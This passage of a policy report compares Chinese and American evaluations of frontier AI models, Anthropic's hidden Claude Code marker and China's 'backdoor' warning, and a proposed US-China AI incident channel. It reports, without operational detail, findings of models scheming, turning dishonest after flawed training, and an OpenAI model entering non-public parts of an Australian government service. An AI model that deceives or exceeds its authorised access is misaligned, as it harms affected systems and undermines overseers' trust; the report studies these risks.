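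DeepSeek's payment remains a reason for caution. Concordia also offers consulting, and an evaluator that hopes for more commissions may soften its emphasis even when its client has no veto. Concordia had also co-written a framework on the risks of open-weight models with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models compared. In its favour, the European AI Office chose Concordia in 2026 as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be. The invitation is some recognition of Concordia's experience, though not an accreditation.

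### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025, two months before CAISI's report on DeepSeek. The laboratory tested 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French) to find out whether any had become too dangerous to release. It did not try to determine which country was ahead.

For each risk, the laboratory's staff consider where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and what capabilities the model would need. They then define a red line, which is an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line, which is an early warning in the form of a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be used routinely with monitoring. In the yellow zone it needs stronger protection and controlled release, and in the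 red zone its developer should suspend development or release until the risk is lower.

No model crossed a red line.

| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green for all models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green for all models |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
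| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most |
| Biology and chemistry | Possibly yellow for most |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because that risk depends on how agents behave together as well as on what a single model can do. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out the yellow zone and said that a firmer judgement would need a closer study of the threats. Unlike a "green" rating, which is a finding, "possibly yellow" therefore mostly reflects uncertainty.

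For cyber offence, for example, the laboratory set the models hacking challenges in which they had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. This measured how much they could help a human attacker. A longer test measured whether they could replace one, by having them go from analysing a flaw to building a working attack by themselves. No model did well enough on either test to cross the yellow line.

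The laboratory also compared the general abilities of the American and Chinese models. The table gives some of the scores as percentages. GAIA consists of tasks that need tools such as a web browser, and USACO is a programming contest.

| Model | GAIA | USACO | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 61.2 | 62.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 60.0 | 28.7 | 60.0 | 82.3 |
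| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 36.4 | 44.6 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 12.1 | 6.5 | 30.0 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 50.3 | 47.9 | 86.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 26.1 | 17.3 | 76.7 | 78.0 |

DeepSeek's model had the highest score for general knowledge and tied for first in mathematics, but it scored well below o4-mini on the two benchmarks the laboratory classes as agentic. CAISI found a similar pattern in September with newer models. A state-backed Chinese laboratory had little reason to exaggerate an American lead, so its results make that part of CAISI's findings more believable.

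The size of the lead is less certain. GAIA's public set has 165 questions, so the 10.9-point gap between o4-mini and R1-0528 is about 18 questions. If the two models were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in 20.

### What the February 2026 update changed

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), re-tested five of the seven areas on 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, none of them from DeepSeek, and five were American: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

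AI45Lab, the project's website, describes the new version as "an incremental update". The update leaves out collusion and, more importantly, biology and chemistry, where the laboratory had been least able to give reassurance in 2025. The summary table also no longer assigns a zone to each risk, so readers have to work out from the separate results whether GPT-5.2 or GLM-4.7 reached the yellow zone.

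The tests became harder. For cyber offence, Liu and colleagues added 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, their test of attacks that a model carries out alone, bringing it to 32 environments. In the shorter hacking challenges, models with better general reasoning were more successful. They solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but failed whenever a task required long planning or difficult analysis of a finished program. When an attempt failed, they seldom found another approach.

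Models have since passed that ceiling. Liu and colleagues stopped adding models on 31 January, and by July Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on the simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used. An attack of that length requires the planning that earlier models lacked. Any conclusion that models are safe because they cannot do something needs frequent checking, and a report every seven months is probably too infrequent to keep track of hacking ability.

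In the new persuasion test, one AI model tried to change another's opinions. Reasoning models were much better at this than the previous generation. A training method the laboratory developed reduced the change in opinion by up to 62%. Results between models may not carry over to people.

In their experiment on deception, Liu and colleagues found that a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was flawed. CrowdStrike had suggested that R1's insecure code was a side effect of political training. The experiment makes it easier to believe that a small part of the training could have side effects, though it tested honesty rather than the security of code.

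Liu and colleagues found that reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection in agents that build up their own memory and tools. A business that relies on such a reminder to keep an agent safe would need something stronger, whichever country the model came from.

### How the tests differ from CAISI's

American and Chinese evaluators use some of the same tools. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both used MMLU-Pro and the science benchmark GPQA. Both also used the hacking benchmark Cybench, as did Concordia. The laboratory also adopted Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI had released publicly.

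| | CAISI | Concordia AI | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Performance, hacking, hijacking, jailbreaks; political answers in 2025 | Cyber offence, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Seven risks, including deception and self-replication |
| Comparison | Chinese models against American ones | Models and model families | Models, grouped as open or closed |
| Control over American safeguards | Off for some tests | None | None |
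| Money | US government | Private; DeepSeek paid for one assessment | State-backed |

Two evaluators can still get very different scores on the same benchmark. The highest Cybench score in Concordia's first report was 40%. In the same quarter, CAISI measured 73.5% for GPT-5 and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. Concordia included GPT-5 in its biology tests. If it also gave GPT-5 Cybench's hacking challenges, the model scored far lower in Concordia's set-up than in CAISI's. Fewer attempts, a shorter time limit or poorer tools could each explain the difference.

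Refusals may also lower American models' scores, because Chinese evaluators cannot have the models' system-level safeguards turned off, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2's capabilities. In its work on V4 Pro-0813, Concordia searched the records for refusals that could distort capability scores. This helps detect the problem but does not show what the model would have done if it had not refused. Chinese tests therefore probably underestimate how dangerous the leading American models could be without their filters.

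Both Chinese programmes published results for Claude, although Anthropic forbids its use in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the exact version names of the models it evaluated but does not explain how it accessed them. Its staff did not need access for some of the general benchmarks because they took scores from a public leaderboard. The risk tests would have required access to the model, perhaps through a cloud company or an intermediary.

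The Chinese programmes differ most from CAISI's in the subjects they cover. Neither scores political answers, prices or downloads, which were part of CAISI's first report. They give much more attention to loss of control, a risk that does not depend on which country a model comes from. This makes their findings harder to use against a rival. Shanghai AI Laboratory lists its models alphabetically within the open and closed groups, so a politician who wanted to claim a Chinese victory would have to compile the comparison from the tables.

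### Whether American developers heard or replied

There is no public sign that Concordia or the laboratory sent its results to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI before publication, or that any of the four replied. Advance notice is in principle most useful for hosted models like theirs, but these reports mostly contain average scores on published tests. They don't describe a particular attack that a developer could block or a criminal could copy, so publishing first did little harm.

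The developers could repeat many of the tests because benchmarks such as Cybench are public. xAI had the strongest reason to do so, given Grok's rising score for loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had received mostly good marks and had little criticism to answer.

A reply would not have reached the Chinese government either, because Concordia is a private organisation and Shanghai AI Laboratory, though state-backed, does research and does not regulate. An official of China's internet regulator took a sharper tone on 1 September 2026, accusing unnamed countries of fabricating test reports to smear others' technology, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

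The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has also re-run tests for the failures that Western developers and researchers disclosed in 2026. It found that some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions, according to 法治日报's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary reprinted from a newspaper of the state news agency Xinhua.

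According to the commentary, some of the original tests ran without the protections of the public products, so they do not measure the risk of everyday use, and the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control. Publication partly served as a warning between governments, because a Chinese state institute could learn of the failures and check them without a formal channel. Information flowed back less easily, because the commentary does not name the models that failed, and an American developer reading it could not tell whether its own was among them.

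## China's security warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology operates, told users to remove or update certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and listed the version numbers. The fault was in the program on the user's computer, not in the Claude model, so the case is more like an ordinary software flaw than like the jailbreaks and hijackings in most published tests.

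### What Anthropic added to the tool

Claude Code is an agent that writes and repairs software. It can read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and it sends requests to a Claude model over the internet. Most users send these requests straight to Anthropic. Others route them through a different address, called a gateway, because their employer manages access that way or they buy access from a reseller. Unauthorised resellers charged as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month, according to Belanger's *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (2026).

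In March 2026 Anthropic began what Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, later called an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The experiment's code was in version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April without mentioning the code in the release notes, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

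*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), by a web developer who published the code, gives the most detailed description. If a user had set a gateway, Claude Code checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. It also compared the gateway's address with a hidden list of Chinese companies, AI firms and resellers, and searched the address for the names of Chinese AI labs. It then recorded the results by slightly changing the punctuation of a line that gives the model today's date.

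The marker could convey only three yes-or-no answers, which have eight possible combinations. It did not contain the gateway's address, the user's name or anything from the user's files. It travelled inside an ordinary request, first to the gateway and then to Anthropic if the gateway passed it on unchanged. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic read the markers on its servers, but the published code cannot show what the company did with them.

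A programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN and Anthropic's own address would not have triggered the check, but a programmer in California whose gateway was on the list would have.

### Publication and Alibaba's ban

The check became public on 30 June. The Decoder credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with the first post, and Thereallo's analysis is dated the same day. Shihipar soon confirmed on X that the check existed. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check "for a while", and would do so in the next day's release.

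On 2 July Alibaba told staff that it had added Claude Code to a list of high-risk software and would ban it from 10 July. The notice cited "back-door risks", according to Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. Alibaba insiders said the ban covered all Anthropic's models and agents and that staff would use Alibaba's own Qoder instead, according to Caixin's *阿里将全面禁用Anthropic编程模型 后者此前承认隐藏代码监控账号* (2026).

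Alibaba had good reason to object, since one of its corporate addresses was on the concealed list, but it also had other reasons to stop using the tool. Anthropic prohibits Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude, and Belanger reported that a source had told Reuters Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if caught breaking the terms. Tencent News' *工信部发布风险提示* (2026) reports that Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group had given employees business accounts through a Singapore entity. Alibaba also stood to gain commercially. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qoder among the Chinese products likely to benefit, along with tools from ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai).

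### The notice of 8 July

NVDB published its warning six days after Alibaba's notice. NVDB's full name translates as the Network Security Threat and Vulnerability Information Sharing Platform, and it is separate from CNNVD, another Chinese database with a similar abbreviation. Li and Chen reported the warning for Reuters, and Yicai's *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026) contains the Chinese text.

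NVDB wrote that it had detected a "backdoor" risk in Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and called the harm severe. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information, including users' location and identity identifiers, to remote servers without their consent. It advised organisations to check their computers at once and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a release without the monitoring code. It also recommended tighter control of the tool's outside connections and closer monitoring of network traffic.

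Some coverage confused the affected versions with the remedy. Asokan (2026), in *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code*, opens by claiming that the latest versions contained the backdoor, but NVDB recommended the latest version as a fix. NVDB's advice was milder than Alibaba's ban because a Chinese company could follow it and keep using Claude Code.

Another Chinese agency, the Ministry of State Security, had warned in June that some services reselling foreign models leaked users' data, substituted cheaper models or contained backdoors, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*. The ministry advised developers to choose authorised platforms, but this was little help to those who wanted Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

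### Covert tracking or protection against abuse

Anthropic replied that the users NVDB was advising should not have had the product, according to Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. Asokan adds that the company described the hidden code as simply a way to stop unauthorised use. The two sides therefore agreed that the check had existed and that it looked for links to China, but disagreed about whether it was legitimate.

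The published code supports NVDB's complaint about consent. Claude Code added the marker without showing a message, and users had no practical way to notice it. Anthropic's reply does not address this complaint, because the check also ran for authorised customers elsewhere who used gateways, and the company had not told them either.

The code supports NVDB's description of the data less strongly. A time zone gives only a rough location. NVDB did not explain what it meant by identity identifiers, but a match with a company's gateway could suggest where a user worked. Thereallo's extract also shows that Claude Code puts the user's email address, when it has one, near the date in the same request. NVDB may have meant this line, though it is in plain words and is not part of the hidden check.

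"Backdoor" is the least accurate part of the warning. The word usually means a hidden way into a computer that bypasses its security controls, but this code sent out a small amount of information and did not give anyone access. LegitMichel777 pointed out that a tool with access to files and commands could be abused for remote control or data theft, but this was a warning about possible misuse of that access. Thereallo called the check "not a malicious feature", but considered it a strange choice for a product that depends on trust.

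Anthropic had a practical reason to keep the marker secret, since a reseller who knows about it can remove it. Thereallo argued that the company could have announced the check and sent the result openly. Thereallo also argued that serious adversaries could evade the check by changing the time zone, the gateway's name or the program. If so, the check was most likely to catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. It may have helped against careless resellers, but Anthropic would need to publish results to show that this benefit justified hiding the check from paying customers.

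For a Chinese company, the hidden check mattered more than the small amount of data. Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Cai Peng, a partner at the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, called it a "direct and unacceptable security risk". A company that found one undisclosed check in a program with access to its source code would reasonably worry about others.

### The dispute over distillation

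Anthropic introduced the check a month after publicly accusing three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Just Security gives the figures for that accusation, and Bork gives the figures for the June accusation against Alibaba. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers the White House's accusation, which came between the two.

| 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
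|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| April | White House | Chinese entities | "Industrial-scale" campaigns |
| June | Anthropic | Operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen models | 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts |
| September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Millions of exchanges |

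Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee and called the campaign the largest known distillation attack on its models. It said the exchanges took place from 22 April to 5 June, a period of 45 days. If the accounts were equally active throughout, each made about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could make that many, so Anthropic could hardly have identified the accounts by volume alone. It needed signs that connected them, such as a shared gateway, which helps explain the purpose of the hidden check.

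The check was in Claude Code throughout the alleged campaign. It evidently did not prevent the campaign, but it may have helped Anthropic trace it. If the accounts reached Claude without using Claude Code, the check would have recorded nothing.

Alibaba had not commented on the accusation when Belanger wrote on 6 July, and Bork, writing after 27 July, also found no comment. Some outside evidence suggests that Qwen learned from Claude. Belanger cites a February study by researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested. A Qwen model sometimes identified itself as Claude. But the study came before the alleged campaign, so it cannot confirm the 28.8 million exchanges. A model could also learn to identify itself as Claude from Claude's answers posted online.

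Distillation is a common technique that American developers also use, and Belanger notes that it is not illegal. Anthropic complained about the fake accounts, the scale of the distillation and the breach of its terms. Bork reported that when US officials announced investigations and possible sanctions, the Chinese government accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" on 27 July and threatened countermeasures.

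On 8 September the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming the six companies in the table. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses.

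The advisory only partly supports Anthropic's charge against Alibaba. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. This earlier accusation makes a later campaign more plausible but doesn't confirm its size. The agencies were also cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations and called them an intentional attack on Chinese progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

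One of the agencies' recommendations was that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This resembles the practice that NVDB had condemned two months earlier. A Chinese institute that tests Claude through a relay could look like a distiller and receive altered answers, which would make its results unreliable.

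The OECD's incident monitor has entries for both complaints, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026) and *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026). The AI-generated explanation in the first refers to a boss's use of AI projections at work, which is unrelated to Claude Code. The entries record that each accusation was made but add no evidence for either.

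### The warning as disclosure

NVDB's warning was in some ways more useful than most published tests of Chinese models. It named the affected versions and a remedy that worked. Anyone with an old copy of Claude Code could confirm the fault, and Anthropic had admitted it. The warning was more useful mainly because the fault was in software. Anthropic could delete the code in a single release, just as DeepSeek could close its exposed database after Wiz's private report.

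Shihipar had announced the removal a week before the warning, so the warning did not cause the fix. NVDB probably relied on other people's work. Its version range starts with the version that LegitMichel777 identified and ends with the one that Thereallo examined. NVDB could have found the same range by comparing versions itself, but the text in Yicai contains no credits or technical evidence. The warning did add reach, since a Chinese company's security staff are more likely to act on a ministry's notice than on a Reddit post.

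The timing was still safe for users, who could install a clean version when NVDB published its warning. A private warning would have achieved little by then and might not have served users well in June either. Coordinated disclosure is designed for mistakes, but Anthropic had written this code on purpose, so a private report could have let the company delete the check without ever telling the people it had marked.

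NVDB did not explain that the check ran only with a gateway, so companies could not tell which of their computers had sent markers. Monitoring network traffic, as NVDB advised, would probably not have revealed the marker either, because it looked like a normal date inside a normal request. To find it, a company would have had to inspect the text of its requests character by character.

The warning's tone was also harsher than that of routine Chinese reports of flaws in the same product. In November 2025 CNNVD listed a bug that could let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. *CNNVD-202511-2168 Information* (2025) describes the bug neutrally, rates it medium severity and links to Anthropic's own advisory. By the usual measures the bug was more dangerous than the marker, because it could run a stranger's code on the user's computer. Some of the difference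 is fair, since the bug was an accident and Anthropic had hidden the marker deliberately. But calling the marker a severe "backdoor" made the warning sound like an accusation of spying. Anthropic responded by disputing its users' right to the product instead of explaining what it had collected.

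## The incident channel agreed in 2026, and the dispute over public testing

When China's vulnerability database published a warning to users about Claude Code in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI but had no channel for passing warnings to each other. In September they announced one for AI incidents. In their statements, they did not say whether it could also be used to share test findings.

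### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The previous official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, blame mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Their goals also differed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised exchange about managing risk. Within a month of the meeting, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, called for a direct line.

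President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and President Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first known exchange took place in September, during trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

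The announcement followed on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. In them, the governments establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the Chinese government said it would take place in November. The White House used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text has AI.

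The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The channel therefore seems to rest on two matching announcements rather than a signed pact.

### What remains unsettled

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November, describing rapid warnings about serious incidents and a dialogue that would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. China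 had not publicly endorsed Bessent's list of subjects, and neither government had announced a date for the November exchange.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. But the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel or a round of the dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of what Bessent told CNBC the next day, doesn't mention them either. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

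The missing threshold matters because an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and EconoTimes discusses it alongside a case from June 2026. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

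If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether they were seeing a company's failed test or an American intelligence operation. A prompt warning would have helped only if they believed it, and a government caught spying could send the same message as an excuse. To convince them, the warning would have needed technical evidence that someone in Beijing could judge, such as records of what the model did.

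Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* similarly argues that unless agencies can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". Both countries have bodies that evaluate models, but China's would struggle to check a warning about a closed American model.

### Whether a test finding would fit the channel

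According to EconoTimes, Bessent said either government would be able to notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. This most naturally means that each country would warn about its own models. In public testing, the tester reports on a rival's model, and most of the results are test findings rather than incidents. The table shows whether some of the disclosures from 2025 and 2026 concern the discloser's own model and whether they report an incident.

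| Disclosure | Affected people outside a test | Concerned a product from the discloser's own country |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the Hugging Face intrusion | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic on Claude's three intrusions | Yes | Yes |
| Wiz on DeepSeek's open database | Yes | No |
| NVDB on Claude Code | Yes | No |
| CAISI on hijacked DeepSeek agents | No | No |
| CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1's code | No | No |
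| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | No | No |

Only the two American companies' reports about their own models meet both conditions. Even those might not have gone to Beijing, because Hugging Face is an American company and the governments have not said whether an incident must cross a border to count.

The channel also suits closed models much better than open-weight ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of what their models do, so they can discover an incident and tell Washington. Z.ai has no such records for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. If a criminal used a copy to attack an American hospital, the hospital and the US government would learn of it long before Z.ai or Beijing did. If each side reported only on its own models, the US would therefore receive few warnings about Chinese ones, even if China were willing to send them. To cover such cases, the channel would need to let the victim's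 government raise an incident.

Several proposals cover more than emergencies. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line for technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals. It also calls for regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line working. It would leave hostile acts by either state to other channels. The September summit may have produced a suitable channel for such acts, since the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

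Some test findings could be part of that routine traffic. Three weeks before the September announcement, Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed "AI vulnerability notification" among the subjects the two governments should be able to communicate about. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Her proposal goes further than what the governments announced, because neither government's text mentions vulnerabilities.

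Sending every jailbreak result down an emergency line would be a mistake, because staff who receive many minor alerts may miss an urgent one. Most findings would fit better into a regular technical meeting. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing meeting modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such meetings last when they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides.

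The test of Kimi K3 may be an exception, because UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before the planned release of the weights. If they had found something much more dangerous, a message to Beijing the same day would have been more useful than a discussion at the next meeting.

### Testing without trust

The best argument for public testing is that it does not depend on goodwill. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without needing an invitation, and China could not delay the results by cancelling a meeting. The two governments went more than two years without official talks on AI, but in that time outsiders learned a good deal about Chinese models from published tests, and Chinese institutes published test results for American models.

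Former US officials make a related argument for dialogue. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking to China gives the United States "visibility" into its successes and failures in AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her warning that without dialogue the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

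Testing a downloaded model is more reliable than talks for learning some of this, because evaluators do not have to take a counterpart's word for how the model behaves. It reveals much less about models still in development or accidents inside a laboratory. The United States would need China to volunteer that information, and Chu's remark about exploiting weaknesses gives Chinese officials a good reason not to.

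Her remark also points to an advantage of publication. A government that privately learns of a flaw in a rival's model can keep it secret for its own spies to use. Once it publishes the flaw, the rival's developer and customers can protect themselves, so the flaw becomes less useful to an attacker. A Chinese developer might reasonably prefer a public report from CAISI to silence, even if it would rather get a private letter first.

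Another possible argument for public testing, that anyone can repeat the tests, is only partly true. Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests, and a Chinese institute has little chance of repeating a test of the most capable American models. Anthropic has refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its Mythos model, and the US government allows only approved American users to have Mythos 5, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. American claims about Chinese models are therefore much easier to check than Chinese claims about American ones.

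### Rankings and bans

Critics object that these reports rank countries and then serve as grounds for excluding a rival's products, and some evidence supports them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented CAISI's first report as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, and Representative LaHood hoped it would help ban DeepSeek from government devices. Quartz (2026) reported that by July 2026 the US government was considering whether to limit American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

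In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees went further, publishing a report that called American companies' adoption of these models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to the news site The Record. They also warned that removing the models later would take years. This concern about dependence on a foreign supplier would apply even if Chinese models passed all of CAISI's tests, so ending public testing would probably not change the minds of politicians who want a ban.

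Test results can also support the case against a general ban. Sherman argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should judge models by measurements rather than by country of origin. His examples include how easily a model is hijacked and how often its code contains flaws, which CAISI and CrowdStrike measured. He accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, but points out that a ban would have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

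Several of the published results support him. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack in CAISI's test, and a Chinese model had the lowest vulnerability score in Booz Allen's test of coding models. A buyer who looked only at the country of origin would miss both facts. Sherman's example is a single emergency, so it shows that access to a Chinese model can be valuable but not how often. A government could also ban the models from ordinary use but exempt security investigators.

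MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments should discuss in the talks how to make open-weight models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem. But they warn the United States against using the talks to push China into abandoning open weights, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such pressure would also be inconsistent with American policy, because the same AI Action Plan that told CAISI to examine Chinese models praised the "geostrategic value" of open models.

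Pressure in either country could make public testing harder. Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to China's most capable models. If such curbs covered downloads, CAISI would have to test those models through a developer's service or an intermediary, as Chinese evaluators do with Claude. It could no longer examine the weights, and American businesses would lose most of the independent evidence they now have about Chinese models.

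### Time to fix, and help for attackers

Another complaint is that publishing without notice gives the developer no time to act. Developers cannot fix weights that people have already downloaded, but with notice DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai could protect the services they run themselves, as DeepSeek did after Wiz warned it privately.

A short notice period would address most of the complaint. An institute could send the developer its results and the inputs it used a week or two before publication, then publish on the agreed date whether or not the developer replied. The institute would give up very little, because the developer could not veto the report. The developer could also catch mistakes, such as the unsuitable settings behind the Japanese institute's first score for GLM-5.3.

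Advance notice to a developer is harder to justify when the developer is about to release a model's weights. If a finding is serious, the institute has to choose between giving the company time to consider it and warning the public before the release. It would make sense to tell the company at once and shorten the notice period to days.

Publication may also help attackers. Government reports mostly avoid spreading jailbreaks by stating how often they succeed and leaving out the inputs. A capability ranking carries a less obvious risk, because criminals can use it to find the free model that is best at hacking. When CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, it informed criminals as well as defenders. But Z.ai had already advertised the model's hacking ability, so CAISI's report gave attackers little they could not read on the developer's own page.

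Publication has a clearer advantage for weaknesses that harm a model's own users, such as vulnerability to hijacking. A private message between governments would not reach a small company in Brazil that had downloaded DeepSeek's weights.

### Whether accusations escalate

Xiao is more worried about the relationship between the governments than about any single flaw. She describes a pattern of "reciprocal actions" in which each side treats the other's AI as a security threat, and warns that it could undermine the dialogue. Her American examples are import restrictions on Chinese robots and power inverters, and possible security reviews of Chinese models. Her Chinese example is NVDB's warning about Claude Code, which she says prompted Alibaba to ban the tool.

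That last detail is wrong. Alibaba told its staff about the ban on 2 July, six days before NVDB's notice. This matters to her argument because Alibaba was reacting to Anthropic's hidden check for users linked to China, which was the first move in this episode. The official warning did not prompt the ban, although it may have made the dispute more prominent.

Most of the actions on Xiao's list are trade measures, which suggests that test reports are a fairly small part of the problem. The timing of events is also evidence against a strong version of her warning. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and the two governments announced the incident channel eight days later. Public criticism evidently did not prevent an agreement, though it may have made the agreement less substantive.

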